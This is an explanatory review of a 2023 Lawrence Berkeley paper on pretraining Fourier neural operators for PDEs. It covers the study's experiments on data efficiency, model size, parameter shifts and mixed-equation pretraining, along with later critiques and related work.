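# Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2023 paper on foundation models for scientific machine learning

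## What the paper asked and how its experiments were built

*Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, by Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues, studies whether one neural network, trained in advance on many solved physics equations, can be used as a starting point for solving new ones with less work. The seven authors worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the University of California, Berkeley, and the International Computer Science Institute. The paper appeared in December 2023 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its field, scientific machine learning, combines machine learning with scientific computing.

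The idea came from language models. Developers of systems such as GPT train one model on a very broad body of text, then adapt it to particular tasks. Researchers usually call this a foundation model, though they disagree about how broad a model must be to qualify as one in science.

### Why solving the same equation again is costly

A partial differential equation, or PDE, relates a quantity that varies over space or time to its own rates of change. Physicists use PDEs to describe heat, flow and waves, among other things. For a metal plate with a few small heaters underneath, the PDE relates how the temperature curves around each point to the heat arriving there. Solving it means working out the temperature everywhere on the plate from the positions of the heaters and the conductivity of the metal.

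Few realistic PDEs have a solution that anyone can write down, so engineers divide space into a fine grid, turn the equation into a very large set of arithmetic relations between neighbouring points, and have a computer solve them. If the quantity also changes over time, the computer repeats the work at every small time step. Chen, Song and colleagues (2024) give an extreme example in *Data-Efficient Operator Learning via Unsupervised Pretraining and In-Context Learning*. Simulating one magnitude 7.0 earthquake in San Francisco, at frequencies up to 10 Hz, takes 42.7 hours on 3,600 nodes of the Summit supercomputer. Finding out how the shaking depends on the soil or the position of the fault requires running the simulation again, perhaps many times. Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) attribute the computational demands of PDE work to this combination of fine grids and repeated evaluation.

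A neural operator is a network meant to skip most of that work. Its input is a function, such as the heat source or a map of conductivity, and its output is another function, the predicted solution. Researchers train it on examples that a conventional solver has already worked out, and each prediction then takes a single pass through the network. But the training examples take a long time to produce. When Chen and colleagues timed 1,000 simulations of a reaction between two diffusing substances, the full solutions took 6,657 seconds on one processor, while preparing just the starting conditions took 30 seconds.

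Researchers usually repeated this work for every problem. Physics-informed neural networks, which build the equation into the training objective, solve one instance at a time, so a change in the source or the conductivity means training again. Neural operators cover a family of instances, but only across the properties that varied in the training examples. *In-Context Operator Learning with Data Prompts for Differential Equation Problems* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that maps a diffusion coefficient (conductivity, in the case of the plate) to the solution while the source stays fixed. Changing the source or adding a term to the equation changes the correct map, so the network needs retraining.

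### The question, and who asked it first

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether pretraining would let a model reach a given accuracy on a new task with far fewer solved examples. Pretraining means training a model on a large, varied dataset before anyone knows the task of interest. The model is then fine-tuned by continuing its training on examples from the new task, which the authors call a downstream task. They compared fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch, which start from random initialisation and learn only from the new task's examples. The authors varied the amount of fine-tuning data, the size of the model, the range of the physical parameters and the mix of equations.

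The US Department of Energy supported the work through its Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing (SciDAC) programme. The authors trained their models on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at the department's NERSC computing centre.

In Berkeley Lab's 2023 announcement of the paper, Michael Mahoney, an author who led the laboratory's machine learning and analytics group, asked whether the methodology behind language models could yield "analogously transformative models in other areas" and said, "Our study is the first to ask this question." The authors are more careful in the paper, where they say that they and Yang and colleagues, whose preprint came out in April 2023, two months before theirs, were the first to consider transfer across both different equations and different data distributions. They also list earlier work that tried transfer learning on neural operators while varying one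 ingredient at a time, such as the shape of the domain or the source function.

Yang and colleagues had pursued the same goal with a different method, in-context operator learning, which involves no fine-tuning. A transformer (the architecture behind language models) receives one to five solved examples of an unknown equation and a new input, then predicts the matching output without changing its weights. They trained it on 19 types of problem, with 1,000 parameter settings per type and 100 solved examples per setting.

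Subramanian and colleagues call the two approaches complementary and argue that the rival study used a much smaller model and much less data, covered simpler systems and did not examine scaling. Whether it used less data depends on whether one counts examples or sampled points. Yang and colleagues had 1.9 million solved examples but sampled each input and output at only 41 to 50 points, while the Berkeley team had 32,768 examples per equation, each a solution at 16,384 points. The Berkeley team has a good claim to the first systematic measurements of how pretraining and fine-tuning scale for neural operators across several equations, but Mahoney's sentence, read at face value, is a broader claim.

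Foundation models were also expected to assist classical solvers rather than replace them. In Berkeley Lab's announcement, Amir Gholami, another author, described them as a head start, supplying a good initial solution that classical methods then refine.

### Three equations with exact answers

All the experiments use three two-dimensional equations, and none of them involves time. In each, u is the unknown solution and f is the source. The first is Poisson's equation:

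−div(K∇u) = f

Here ∇u is the slope of u, and K is a two-by-two matrix that sets how readily the quantity spreads in each direction. In words, whatever the source adds at a point has to spread away from it, at a rate that depends on K. It is the steady state of the heated plate. The advection-diffusion equation adds a current with velocity v, which carries the quantity along while it spreads, as wind does with smoke:

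−div(K∇u) + v·∇u = f

The Helmholtz equation normally describes waves of a single frequency, such as a steady tone in a room. The authors print it as follows, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u and ω, which they call the wavenumber, is positive:

−Δu + ωu = f

The domain is a unit square covered by a grid of 128 by 128 points. Its boundaries are periodic, so anything leaving through the right edge comes back in at the left. Within any one example, K, v and ω are constant across the square.

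Constant coefficients and periodic boundaries make these equations easy to solve exactly. The tool is the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function on the square as a sum of waves. Taking a derivative of a wave only multiplies it by a number, so the differential equation turns into a separate division for each wave. For Poisson's equation the solution is

u = F⁻¹[ F(f) / (k₁₁kₓ² + k₂₂k_y² + 2k₁₂kₓk_y) ]

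where F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse, kₓ and k_y are a wave's frequencies in the two directions, and k₁₁, k₂₂ and k₁₂ are the entries of K. A solver transforms the source, divides each wave's amplitude by the bracketed number, and transforms back. The division fails for the wave of zero frequency, the constant part, so the source must average to zero over the square, and a convention has to fix the average of the solution. The denominator grows with the square of the frequency, which is why solutions of Poisson's equation look so much smoother than their sources.

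The same calculation gives an odd result for the Helmholtz equation. As printed, the equation leads to the divisor kₓ² + k_y² + ω. Both parts are positive, so a larger ω can only shrink each wave. Physicists usually call this damping equation the screened Poisson equation. On a unit periodic square, the smallest non-zero value of kₓ² + k_y² is 4π², about 39.5, so raising ω from 1 to 10 (the pretraining range) would shrink the strongest varying wave by less than a fifth and the others by less. Yet Subramanian and colleagues describe the solutions as highly oscillatory and very sensitive to ω.

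The usual Helmholtz equation, −Δu − ω²u = f, would fit that description. Its divisor is kₓ² + k_y² − ω². When ω is 6 or 9, this is close to zero for some waves, and those waves dominate the solution.

The follow-up paper by Chen and colleagues, who include three of the original authors, does not resolve the matter. Its appendix gives the same formula with ω positive, but again describes oscillating solutions and introduces the equation as a time-independent form of the wave equation. The name "Helmholtz" does not settle it either, because some software, such as spectraldiffx's *Spectral Elliptic PDE Solvers*, also uses it for the damped form. The follow-up's data can be checked in gen_data_helmholtz.py, a script in its code repository, jsong2333333's *Data Generation*. A misprint seems more likely, because the authors consistently report sensitivity to ω. If they had solved the printed formula,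 the third equation would be closely related to the first, and the tests that mix equations would be easier than they look.

### How the authors sampled the data

Each training example pairs the inputs (the source and the coefficients) with the exact solution. The authors built each source from Gaussian bumps with a standard deviation of 1/32 of the square's width and centres 1/16 of the width apart. They drew each bump's height at random between 0 and 1, then set between 20 and 80 per cent of the heights to zero. As a result, some sources cover most of the square and others consist of scattered spots.

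For the matrix K they drew a random direction θ and a number e, and set K = R⁻¹DR, where R is a rotation by θ and D is the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and e. The number e measures how lopsided the spreading is. In pretraining it ran from 1, equal in all directions, to 5, five times stronger along one axis than along the other. For advection-diffusion they also drew a random direction for the current and scaled its speed to control the ratio

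Ψ = ‖v·∇u‖ / ‖div(K∇u)‖

which compares the strength of carrying with that of spreading and ran from 0.2 to 1 in pretraining. For Helmholtz they drew whole-number values of ω from 1 to 10.

The authors varied all of these inputs at once. Earlier studies, including the one that introduced the Fourier neural operator, had held some inputs fixed. For a network trained that way, any change to the source produces out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs outside the range covered by the training data. Because the authors varied both sources and coefficients from the start, they could deliberately move one physical parameter out of range and measure its effect separately.

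They generated 32,768 training examples for each problem, plus 4,096 for validation (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and another 4,096 for testing.

### Inside the network

The only architecture in the study is the Fourier neural operator, or FNO, which Duruisseaux and colleagues call the most influential and widely adopted neural operator. Its input is a stack of 128 by 128 grids, one per quantity. Poisson's equation needs four: the source and the three distinct entries of K, each copied to every grid point. An initial step turns the stack into d grids, or channels, where d is a size that the designer picks. A series of identical layers follows, and each performs these steps:

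1. Take the Fourier transform of every channel, which gives an amplitude for each wave.
2. Keep the waves up to a cutoff frequency m in each direction and drop the rest. On this grid the cutoff can be at most 64.
3. For each remaining wave, multiply its d amplitudes by a learned d-by-d matrix of complex numbers. This reweights the wave and mixes the channels.
4. Transform back to the grid.
5. Separately, multiply the d original values at each grid point by another learned matrix, W, and add the result.
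6. Apply a fixed nonlinear function at every point.

In symbols, a layer turns X into σ(WX + F⁻¹[Φ·F(X)]), where Φ stands for the learned matrices of step 3 and σ for the nonlinear function. Φ contains nearly all the parameters, and their number grows with the square of both m and d. The authors varied m and d to build models with 64,000 to 256 million parameters.

The layer resembles the exact solution of Poisson's equation, since both transform to waves, multiply, and transform back. The network still has something to learn, because the right multiplier depends on K, which is an input, and only the nonlinear steps can combine K with the source. But the problems and the architecture suit each other unusually well, and the authors cite the periodic boundaries as a reason for choosing the FNO. They name the restriction to this one architecture as the main limitation.

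These three equations can be solved without a neural network. The exact Poisson solver performs one Fourier transform and one inverse, while a single FNO layer performs d of each. The equations are test problems rather than applications, and they are useful because the authors could produce tens of thousands of exact answers with little compute and control how far each new task differed from the old ones. The authors also artificially imposed the scarcity of downstream data that motivates the approach.

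### Normalisation, training and the measure of error

The inputs differ in size by factors of up to 100, and the authors found that the FNO could perform quite poorly without rescaling, especially when several physical quantities entered together. They rescaled in two stages. First they divided each example's source and coefficients by the ratio of that source's size to the median source size in the training set. Multiplying both the source f and the coefficients K by ten leaves the solution of Poisson's equation unchanged, and this step turns the two versions into identical inputs, so the network does not have to learn the equivalence from data. Then they divided each coefficient by its median over the training set, which brought different quantities, such as velocity and diffusion rate, to a similar size.

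Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and exact solutions over 500 passes through the data, and the authors kept the version with the lowest validation error. Training on the full 32,768 examples took about two and a half hours on four Nvidia A100 processors, a small run by the standards of language models.

For each downstream task, the authors fine-tuned the pretrained model and trained a new one from scratch on the same examples, using training sets that doubled in size from eight examples to 32,768. They also tested the pretrained model without fine-tuning, which they call zero-shot use; few-shot means fine-tuning on roughly tens of examples. They tried five learning rates for every combination of model and dataset size. This made the comparison fairer, because the best rate for a handful of examples was much lower than the best rate for thousands, and a single fixed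 rate could have put either model at a disadvantage.

The score throughout is the relative error, ‖u − u₀‖ / ‖u₀‖, averaged over the test examples, where u is the prediction and u₀ is the exact solution. A score of 0.01 means the error averages one per cent of the size of the solution.

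## How results changed with more data and larger models

### Sixty-four examples against eight thousand

In the first experiment, Subramanian and colleagues pretrained a model on Poisson problems with an anisotropy (the lopsidedness e) between 1 and 5, then fine-tuned it on problems with an anisotropy between 5 and 10. The two ranges meet but do not overlap, so the new task was only moderately out-of-distribution. The fine-tuned model reached a relative error of one per cent with about 64 examples of the new task, while a model trained from scratch needed about 8,000. The training sets doubled in size at each step, so the exact figure is presumably 8,192, or 128 times as many. The researchers round this ratio to "about 100×".

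The researchers repeated the experiment on the advection-diffusion equation. In the new task, advection was one to two times as strong as diffusion, whereas in pretraining it had been at most equally strong. The pattern was the same, again with a roughly hundredfold gain for medium-sized training sets.

The advantage of pretraining shrinks as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. As that number approaches 32,768, the number used in pretraining, the pretrained model and the model trained from scratch end up with similar errors. This is unsurprising, because by then the model trained from scratch has been trained on as many problems from the target range as the pretrained model was from the neighbouring range.

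The pretrained model did well on the new range without any fine-tuning, which is a real result. But its lead at zero examples means less than it appears to, because it is compared with an untrained, randomly initialised network, which almost anything would beat. The comparison becomes informative at eight examples.

The search over learning rates covered both pretrained models and those trained from scratch, so better tuning does not explain the advantage of pretraining. Luck in the downstream training does not explain it either. The researchers repeated both experiments with five random seeds and found little variation, though somewhat more when training from scratch. As described, the repeats cover only training on the new task, so they do not test whether a second pretrained model would have transferred as well as the first.

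The figure of 64 includes only the examples used for training. The researchers also tuned every model on the full validation set of 4,096 solved examples, which someone who had only 64 could not do. Both models had the same help, so the comparison between them is still valid. A much smaller validation set might have worked nearly as well.

### When pretraining pays for itself

The comparison also leaves out the 32,768 solved examples used in pretraining. Each new task like the Poisson one takes 64 examples with pretraining and 8,192 without. After four such tasks, a team that pretrained has used 33,024 examples in total, and a team that trained from scratch has used 32,768. Pretraining requires fewer examples overall only from the fifth task, when the totals are 33,088 and 40,960.

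This assumes that every example takes the same compute to generate and every task saves the same number of examples. The paper estimates that pretraining generally saves between 1,000 and 10,000 examples when the fine-tuning set is small. At 1,000 per task, the savings would offset the pretraining examples only with the 33rd task, and at 10,000, with the fourth. The compute assumption matters more. If each example of the new task took ten times as much compute as a pretraining example, say because it needed a finer grid, the first task would save the equivalent of 81,280 pretraining examples, enough to offset the whole pretraining set. That is probably the best practical case for pretraining, but it depends on transfer from simulations that need little compute to ones that need much more, and in these experiments both kinds needed equally little.

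Pretraining took a modest 10 processor-hours (two and a half hours on four processors). If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, training a model from scratch on 8,192 examples takes about 2.5 processor-hours, and fine-tuning the pretrained model on 64 takes about a minute. Pretraining therefore also starts to save computing time at the fifth task. Trying five learning rates multiplies the total time by five both with and without pretraining, so the saving still starts at the fifth task.

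All of this compares one neural network with another. A user also has the option of running a classical solver and training nothing. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, calculate how many solutions a user must need before a network becomes the cheaper choice:

N* = B / (C_classical − C_network)

B is the computation needed to generate the data and train the network, and the other two terms are the computation each method needs for one solution. The classical solver runs at a reduced resolution so that it is no more accurate than the network. On simple periodic equations, the break-even point could be hundreds of thousands of solutions. For flows past several obstacles, which take far more computation to simulate, a few thousand were typically enough.

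Zhang and colleagues exclude pretraining from B because it is shared across many later tasks. That is reasonable for a public model with hundreds of users, but much less so for a model that a laboratory plans to use for only three tasks.

In *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a simpler lower limit on the number of queries needed to break even. If each training example requires at least one classical solution, a network has to answer more queries than it had training examples before it saves any computation. In their own test on Darcy flow (seepage through porous ground), an FNO with an error below one per cent needed more than 30,000 queries to break even. By their rule, cutting the training set from 8,192 examples to 64 lowers the minimum number of queries for a task by a factor of 128, apart from the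 task's share of the pretraining. Needing fewer examples is therefore useful even if the network's accuracy does not improve. For the Berkeley team's own equations, though, no number of queries would be enough, because the exact Fourier solution takes less computation than one pass through the network.

### Four model sizes

In the second experiment the authors repeated these comparisons with models of four sizes, from 64,000 to 256 million parameters. They set the size through the number of channels d, or width, and the frequency cutoff m. Assuming the usual four layers, the published values of d and m reproduce the sizes almost exactly:

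| Width d | Cutoff m | 16 × d² × m² | Nominal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 65,536 | 64 thousand |
| 16 | 16 | 1,048,576 | 1 million |
| 32 | 32 | 16,777,216 | 16 million |
| 128 | 32 | 268,435,456 | 256 million |

Each retained wave has its own d-by-d matrix, which accounts for the d². A standard two-dimensional FNO retains 2m² waves, because it needs both positive and negative frequencies in one of the two directions. Every matrix entry is a complex number, stored as two real ones, and there are four layers, so the factor of 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. Each row has 16 times as many parameters as the one before. The first step raises only the cutoff, the second doubles both the cutoff and the width, and the third raises only the width. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more frequencies from that of more channels.

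The smallest model's error never fell below one per cent, with or without pretraining and however many examples it had. The authors attribute this to insufficient capacity, and the model's frequency cutoff is a likely cause. The narrow bumps in the sources contain plenty of waves with frequencies of 4 and above, which Poisson's equation damps but doesn't remove. A rough calculation from the published sampling rules suggests that dropping these waves from the solution would leave an error of 7 to 10 per cent. The network can recover some of this detail through the part of each layer that works point by point, but not easily. With a cutoff of 16, the waves beyond the limit contribute almost nothing to the solution.

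Larger models had lower errors both when trained from scratch and when fine-tuned, but fine-tuning improved more with size. After fine-tuning, the 256-million-parameter model had the lowest errors across a wide range of dataset sizes. The trends were similar for advection-diffusion.

The researchers do not test why pretraining helps the largest model, but the amount of data suggests a reason. Sixty-four solutions on a 128-by-128 grid give about a million numbers to fit, and the largest model has 256 parameters for each. That is too little data to determine the weights of a model trained from scratch, so much of its behavior between the examples depends on its initial weights. The pretraining set has about 537 million numbers, or two for each parameter. A pretrained model starts the new task with its extra capacity already in use, and fine-tuning only has to adjust its weights.

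The result holds for a new task close to the old one, but larger models may not extrapolate better in general. *PDEInvBench* (2026), which covers the reverse problem of inferring an equation's parameters from its solution, reports that larger FNO-based models, up to 50 million parameters, interpolated better but did not necessarily extrapolate better.

### The burden of tuning

Comparing the recipes fairly took many training runs. Four model sizes, 13 training-set sizes and five learning rates make 260 runs for each recipe on each equation, if every combination was tested. That was feasible because each run took a few hours or less, but it would not be for models that take weeks to train.

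Li, Yoo and Yang (2025), in *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators*, looked for a way to tune a small FNO and reuse its settings on a large one. This fails under standard training because the best learning rate changes with model size. For a three-dimensional FNO on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, the best learning rate fell from 0.0018 to 0.00074 as the cutoff rose from 3 to 24 and the model grew from 1.7 million to 906 million parameters.

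Their solution is based on how strongly a Fourier layer can amplify its input. The layer handles each wave separately, so this depends on the largest of its random weights rather than their average. The largest weight grows slowly as the number of weights increases, like √(D log K) for a problem in D dimensions with cutoff K. Li and colleagues therefore shrink both the starting weights and the learning rate of the Fourier part by that factor. Going from a cutoff of 3 to 24 means multiplying the learning rate by √(log 3 / log 24), or about 0.59. With this correction, the best learning rate stayed roughly constant across sizes, as did the best batch size (the number of examples per update) in their tests on Darcy flow.

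On Navier-Stokes, tuning small models and carrying the settings over to the full model gave an error of 5.34 per cent, against 5.69 per cent from tuning the full model directly, and used 0.30 times as much computing. On two-dimensional Darcy flow, the error was 1.22 per cent, against 1.25 per cent from direct tuning, but the method used 1.38 times as much computing because the small models did not take much less computing to train than the large one. The method is therefore useful for very large models, which take the most computing to tune directly.

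Li and colleagues' method removes only part of the Berkeley team's tuning work. The theory covers changes in the cutoff. For changes in width, such as the step from 16 million to 256 million parameters, Li and colleagues point to earlier work on other architectures. They also trained all their models from scratch, and their method does not predict how the best learning rate for fine-tuning depends on the number of new examples. Because of that dependence, the Berkeley team had to search for the best learning rate again at every training-set size.

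### What "scaling" leaves out

The word "scaling" in the paper's subtitle refers to the size of the model and of the fine-tuning set. The pretraining set stayed at 32,768 examples per equation, so the break-even calculation doesn't account for whether fewer would have been enough. If 8,192 pretraining examples had worked just as well, pretraining would have broken even with the second task.

Later studies varied the amount of pretraining data. *MORPH* (2025), on a model pretrained on several kinds of PDE data, reports losses that fell steadily as the pretraining set grew. *Transferable Fast Calorimeter Shower Generation via Multi-Geometry Pre-training* (2026) covers particle physics models that imitate simulated sprays of particles in a detector. A model pretrained on 100,000 simulated sprays transferred worse than one pretrained on about four million when there were few examples from the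 new detector, but the two did equally well with 10,000 new examples. If the same held for PDEs, the right amount of pretraining would depend on how much new data was available.

The Berkeley team did not fit a scaling law. In language-model research, a scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it. Developers use it to decide how large a model to train before paying for it. With four model sizes and a fixed pretraining set, the team could show that larger models did better in these tests, but could not predict how much better the next size up would be.

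Four of the seven authors later took up that question for weather forecasting in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026), using a transformer instead of an FNO. They fixed a computing budget, trained models of several sizes on as much data as the budget allowed, and noted which size gave the lowest error. The best size followed a clear trend across budgets from 6 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, and they extended this trend to two much larger runs, with models of 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters. In both runs, the error began to level off before it reached the predicted value. The team suspects that the runs were limited by the data's resolution and by its amount, since the models had to go through the historical record of about 350,000 hourly snapshots repeatedly.

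## What happened when the physics changed or equations were mixed

The comparison between 64 examples and 8,000 came from one moderate change in the physics. In their third experiment, Subramanian and colleagues tried smaller and larger changes. They kept the equations, the grid and the way of drawing sources the same. For Poisson's equation, they changed only the range of the anisotropy e, and for the advection-diffusion equation, only the range of Ψ, the ratio of advection to diffusion.

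Such tests are easier to design in physics than in language or vision, because researchers often know the relevant parameters and can say how much a new task differs from the old ones. The paper also describes a difficulty with changing a physical parameter. A new value can give the solution features that no earlier example had, such as much finer detail, whereas a new set of photographs may differ from the old set in its colours.

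### Four sizes of shift

| Shift | Anisotropy e (pretraining: 1 to 5) | Ratio Ψ (pretraining: 0.2 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Mild | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Medium | 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 |
| Large | 10 to 20 | 2 to 5 |

The paper's table has a misprint in the Ψ column, where both "none" and "mild" are listed as 0.2 to 0.4 in the preprint and the published version. A figure in the appendix labels the missing task 0.4 to 1.6, which makes more sense because half of that range lies inside the pretraining range, just as half of 2.5 to 7.5 does.

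If the axis of fast diffusion runs parallel to one side of the square, and the source is a single wave along that axis with a wavelength of 1, the exact solution is the same wave multiplied by 1/(4π²e). The multiplier is 0.0253 at e = 1 and 0.0051 at e = 5, the upper end of the pretraining range. It falls to 0.0025 at e = 10 and 0.0013 at e = 20. A model that treated every value of e above 5 as 5 would make this wave twice as tall as it should be at e = 10, and four times as tall at e = 20.

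The same mistake would cause a smaller relative error if the source also contained waves along the slow axis. Those waves keep their multiplier of 0.0253 whatever e is, so they make up most of the solution. With one such wave of equal height added, the relative error from ignoring the shift is about 10 per cent at e = 10 and 15 per cent at e = 20. Some of the pretrained model's success on shifted tasks probably comes from this unchanged part of the problem. But to reach an error of one per cent, the level used in the first experiment, the model must still get the fast direction roughly right.

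With no shift, the pretrained Poisson model did very well without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning it on the new examples made no difference. This is to be expected, because if the pretraining values of e were drawn evenly between 1 and 5, about 12,300 of the 32,768 pretraining examples already fell between 1 and 2.5. A model trained from scratch had errors orders of magnitude larger until its training set approached the size of the pretraining set.

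With a mild shift, the zero-shot error rose but stayed low, far below that of a model trained from scratch. Fine-tuning on a few examples reduced it further, and additional examples helped less. With a medium shift, where the ranges no longer overlap, the zero-shot error rose again and the model needed more fine-tuning to recover. With a large shift, the pretrained model did poorly both without fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on a few examples. It still did better than a model trained from scratch, but both had high errors.

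The advection-diffusion results followed the same pattern. Zero-shot accuracy declined gradually as Ψ moved away from the pretraining range, fine-tuning restored it, and the largest shift required the most examples.

Subramanian and colleagues also estimated how many examples pretraining saved at each size of shift. A model trained from scratch usually needed thousands to tens of thousands of examples to match a fine-tuned model. The exception was the large Poisson shift, where they describe the advantage as smaller but still substantial. If anything, their plot understates the benefit for the other shifts, because it leaves out every case where the pretrained model beat a model trained from scratch on all 32,768 examples.

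It is not clear why the large Poisson shift was harder. The paper suggests that strongly anisotropic problems are difficult for any network and may require more data. It also cautions that shifts in different systems are hard to compare, so a "large" shift may be a bigger change for Poisson's equation than for advection-diffusion.

Neither the parameter ranges nor the single-wave calculation shows this. The largest e is four times the pretraining maximum, and the largest Ψ is five times the maximum. For one wave, advection displaces the solution and multiplies its amplitude by 1/√(1 + Ψ²), which is 0.71 at Ψ = 1 and 0.20 at Ψ = 5. The wave shrinks 3.6-fold between the edge of the pretraining range and the far end of the large shift, compared with fourfold for Poisson. By that measure the two shifts are about the same size, yet the results differed. A user can expect a larger parameter shift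 to require more fine-tuning, but cannot tell from the size of the shift how much more.

### One model for three equations

In the fourth experiment, the researchers pretrained a single model on all three equations, using the same pretraining ranges as before (1 to 10 for the Helmholtz wavenumber ω). The model has an input channel for every quantity used in any of the equations. When an equation lacks a term, they fill that term's channel with zeros.

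| Equation | Source f | Diffusion matrix K | Velocity v | Wavenumber ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | varies | varies | zero | zero |
| Advection-diffusion | varies | varies | varies | zero |
| Helmholtz | varies | identity matrix | zero | varies |

The network never receives the name of an equation. It doesn't need one, because all three equations, as printed, are special cases of a longer one:

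−div(K∇u) + v·∇u + ωu = f

Setting v and ω to zero leaves Poisson's equation. Setting only ω to zero leaves advection-diffusion, and setting v to zero and K to the identity matrix leaves Helmholtz. (If the experiments used the usual Helmholtz equation, −ω² replaces ω and the rest is unchanged.) A zero in the velocity channels therefore correctly indicates that there is no current. Two problems with the same source and K but different velocities are different inputs, and pretraining has fitted the network to give each its own solution.

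This simple method works only when the coefficients identify the equation. If one equation contained the term cu² and another the term cu³, the channel for c would hold the same number for both, and the network could not tell them apart. The authors acknowledge that their recipe may need "more sophisticated prompting" when only the form of the equation changes. An equation with a new kind of coefficient would also need an extra channel, for which the network would have no pretrained weights.

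The researchers compared the model pretrained on a mix of equations with models pretrained on one equation and with models trained from scratch. They used two tasks per equation, one inside the pretraining range and one partly outside it.

On Poisson's equation, the mixed model kept the Poisson-only model's advantage over training from scratch, with and without fine-tuning. This held for tasks with e from 1 to 2.5 and from 2.5 to 7.5. The same was true for advection-diffusion tasks with Ψ from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.4 to 1.6.

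For Helmholtz, the mixed model also did well when ω ran from 1 to 5. When ω ran from 2 to 12, performance dropped markedly, including for models trained from scratch. The model pretrained on Helmholtz alone did about as well as the mixed model, so mixing did not cause the drop.

The authors explain this drop by noting that slight changes in ω introduce more oscillation into the solution, so the task can be harder even though the shift looks small and pretraining had already covered nine of the new task's 11 whole-number values of ω. The usual Helmholtz equation supports this. Solving it divides each wave in the source by kₓ² + k_y² − ω². At ω = 12, this divisor is about 14 for waves that repeat twice along one side of the square and do not vary along the other, and at least 53 in size for every other wave. If the source contains equal amounts of each wave, the solution therefore contains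 nearly four times as much of these waves as of any other. These waves do not dominate at any whole-number ω from 1 to 10, so the new task includes solutions dominated by a finer pattern than any that dominated the pretraining solutions.

In the equation as printed, raising ω from 10 to 12 would shrink the strongest varying wave by only 4 per cent. That would barely affect a network's performance, so the drop is further evidence that the equation is misprinted.

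### Did one equation help with another?

The paper calls the success of the mixed model its "most compelling conclusion". One set of weights handled three equations about as well as three separate sets did, so a laboratory could maintain one model instead of three.

The mixed model matched the single-equation models but did not beat them. If the authors combined the three full datasets, it trained on 98,304 examples, a third from each equation, so for any one task it had seen 65,536 extra examples of other equations. These had no visible effect on its performance, good or bad. The case for foundation models in language depends on shared structure that lets training on one kind of text improve performance on another. This experiment did not find an equivalent for PDEs.

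The paper did not test transfer to a new equation. Every downstream task used an equation that the model had already seen in pretraining. According to the methods section, the out-of-distribution tasks kept the same equation and changed the range of its coefficients. Berkeley Lab announced that the model excelled in applications "with different governing equations". The equations differed from one another, but a reader could easily conclude that some were new to the model.

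Two harder tests are missing from the paper. The team already had the data for the first, which was to pretrain a model on Poisson and advection-diffusion, fine-tune it on Helmholtz, and compare it with one trained from scratch. The second was to give the mixed model a problem with both a current and an ωu term, a combination that never occurred in pretraining. This second test would have shown whether the network had learned the effect of each term separately or had only learned three types of problem.

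The omission matters because the authors say in their introduction that an important aspect of a foundation model is its ability to perform tasks seemingly different from those it was trained on. (The preprint calls this "emergence", a word that the published version drops.) A change in anisotropy from 5 to 10 is a different task only in a weak sense.

### The dispute over the term

In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) object that researchers increasingly call their models foundation models without showing that they deserve the name. They propose that a foundation model in computational science must learn from data and train on a broad range of physical systems or types of application. It must then generalise widely across scientific problems, geometries, tasks and physical conditions without training from scratch or changing its structure.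 These tasks include predicting solutions, inferring unknown parameters and controlling a system. Half of the 12 authors work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory.

Choi and colleagues use the finite element method as their standard of comparison. It divides an object into small pieces, approximates the solution on each with simple polynomials, and joins the pieces. Engineers can use the same software for bridges, blood flow and electromagnetic fields by changing the inputs. Choi and colleagues do not count the method as a foundation model because it does not learn from data, but they want learned models to be similarly reusable. They also list desirable but optional qualities: consistency with physical laws, reliable extrapolation in space and time, improvement with more data, and mathematical guarantees.

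Choi and colleagues write that for pretrained FNOs "the adaptation cost remains high and the generalization narrow", citing the Berkeley paper. Later in the article, they discuss its three equations and zero-filled channels in detail and judge it more favorably. They call it a notable early effort and credit it with training on diverse physical systems, reusing one model without structural changes, and scaling with data. They still object that it covers only linear elliptic equations and builds in no physical constraints, such as conservation laws. In a linear equation, doubling the source doubles the solution; elliptic equations typically describe steady states.

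The criticism that the paper is "narrow" is fair, and crediting it with diverse physical systems may even be too generous, since one short formula covers all three equations. The complaint about how much adaptation demands is weaker. Choi and colleagues give no figure, and 64 examples for a medium shift is not many. The complaint fits the large Poisson shift better. They argue that a new task in practice may bring a new geometry, resolution or type of equation, and that a single three-dimensional simulation can contain millions or even trillions of values. That may well make fine-tuning demanding in real applications, but the Berkeley experiments involved none of those changes. Choi and colleagues' own definition does not require physical constraints, and they leave open whether it should.

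The proposed alternative, the data-driven finite element method (DD-FEM), keeps the structure of the classical method but replaces the polynomials with functions learned from simulations of small pieces. A solver then assembles the pieces and solves the governing equations over the whole object. Because training needs only small simulations, the data take less computation to produce, and the assembled object can be much larger than anything in the training set. In one example, the method trained on simulations of two-by-two blocks of porous material and predicted steady flow through arrays of up to 16 by 16 blocks, about 24 times faster than a full simulation and with an error below 4 per cent.

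The Berkeley team did not attempt extrapolation to larger objects. However, DD-FEM, like the Berkeley models, was not tested on equations absent from its training data. To demonstrate generalisation across types of PDE, Choi and colleagues trained one network on 4,000 snapshots from Poisson problems and 101,000 from Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow. They then tested it on new cases of the same two equations, with average errors of about 6 and 1 per cent. DD-FEM also still has to solve the governing equations for each new problem, whereas an FNO produces its answer in one pass. DD-FEM is a reasonable way to make learned components reusable, though perhaps closer to an improved solver than to what most machine-learning researchers mean by a foundation model.

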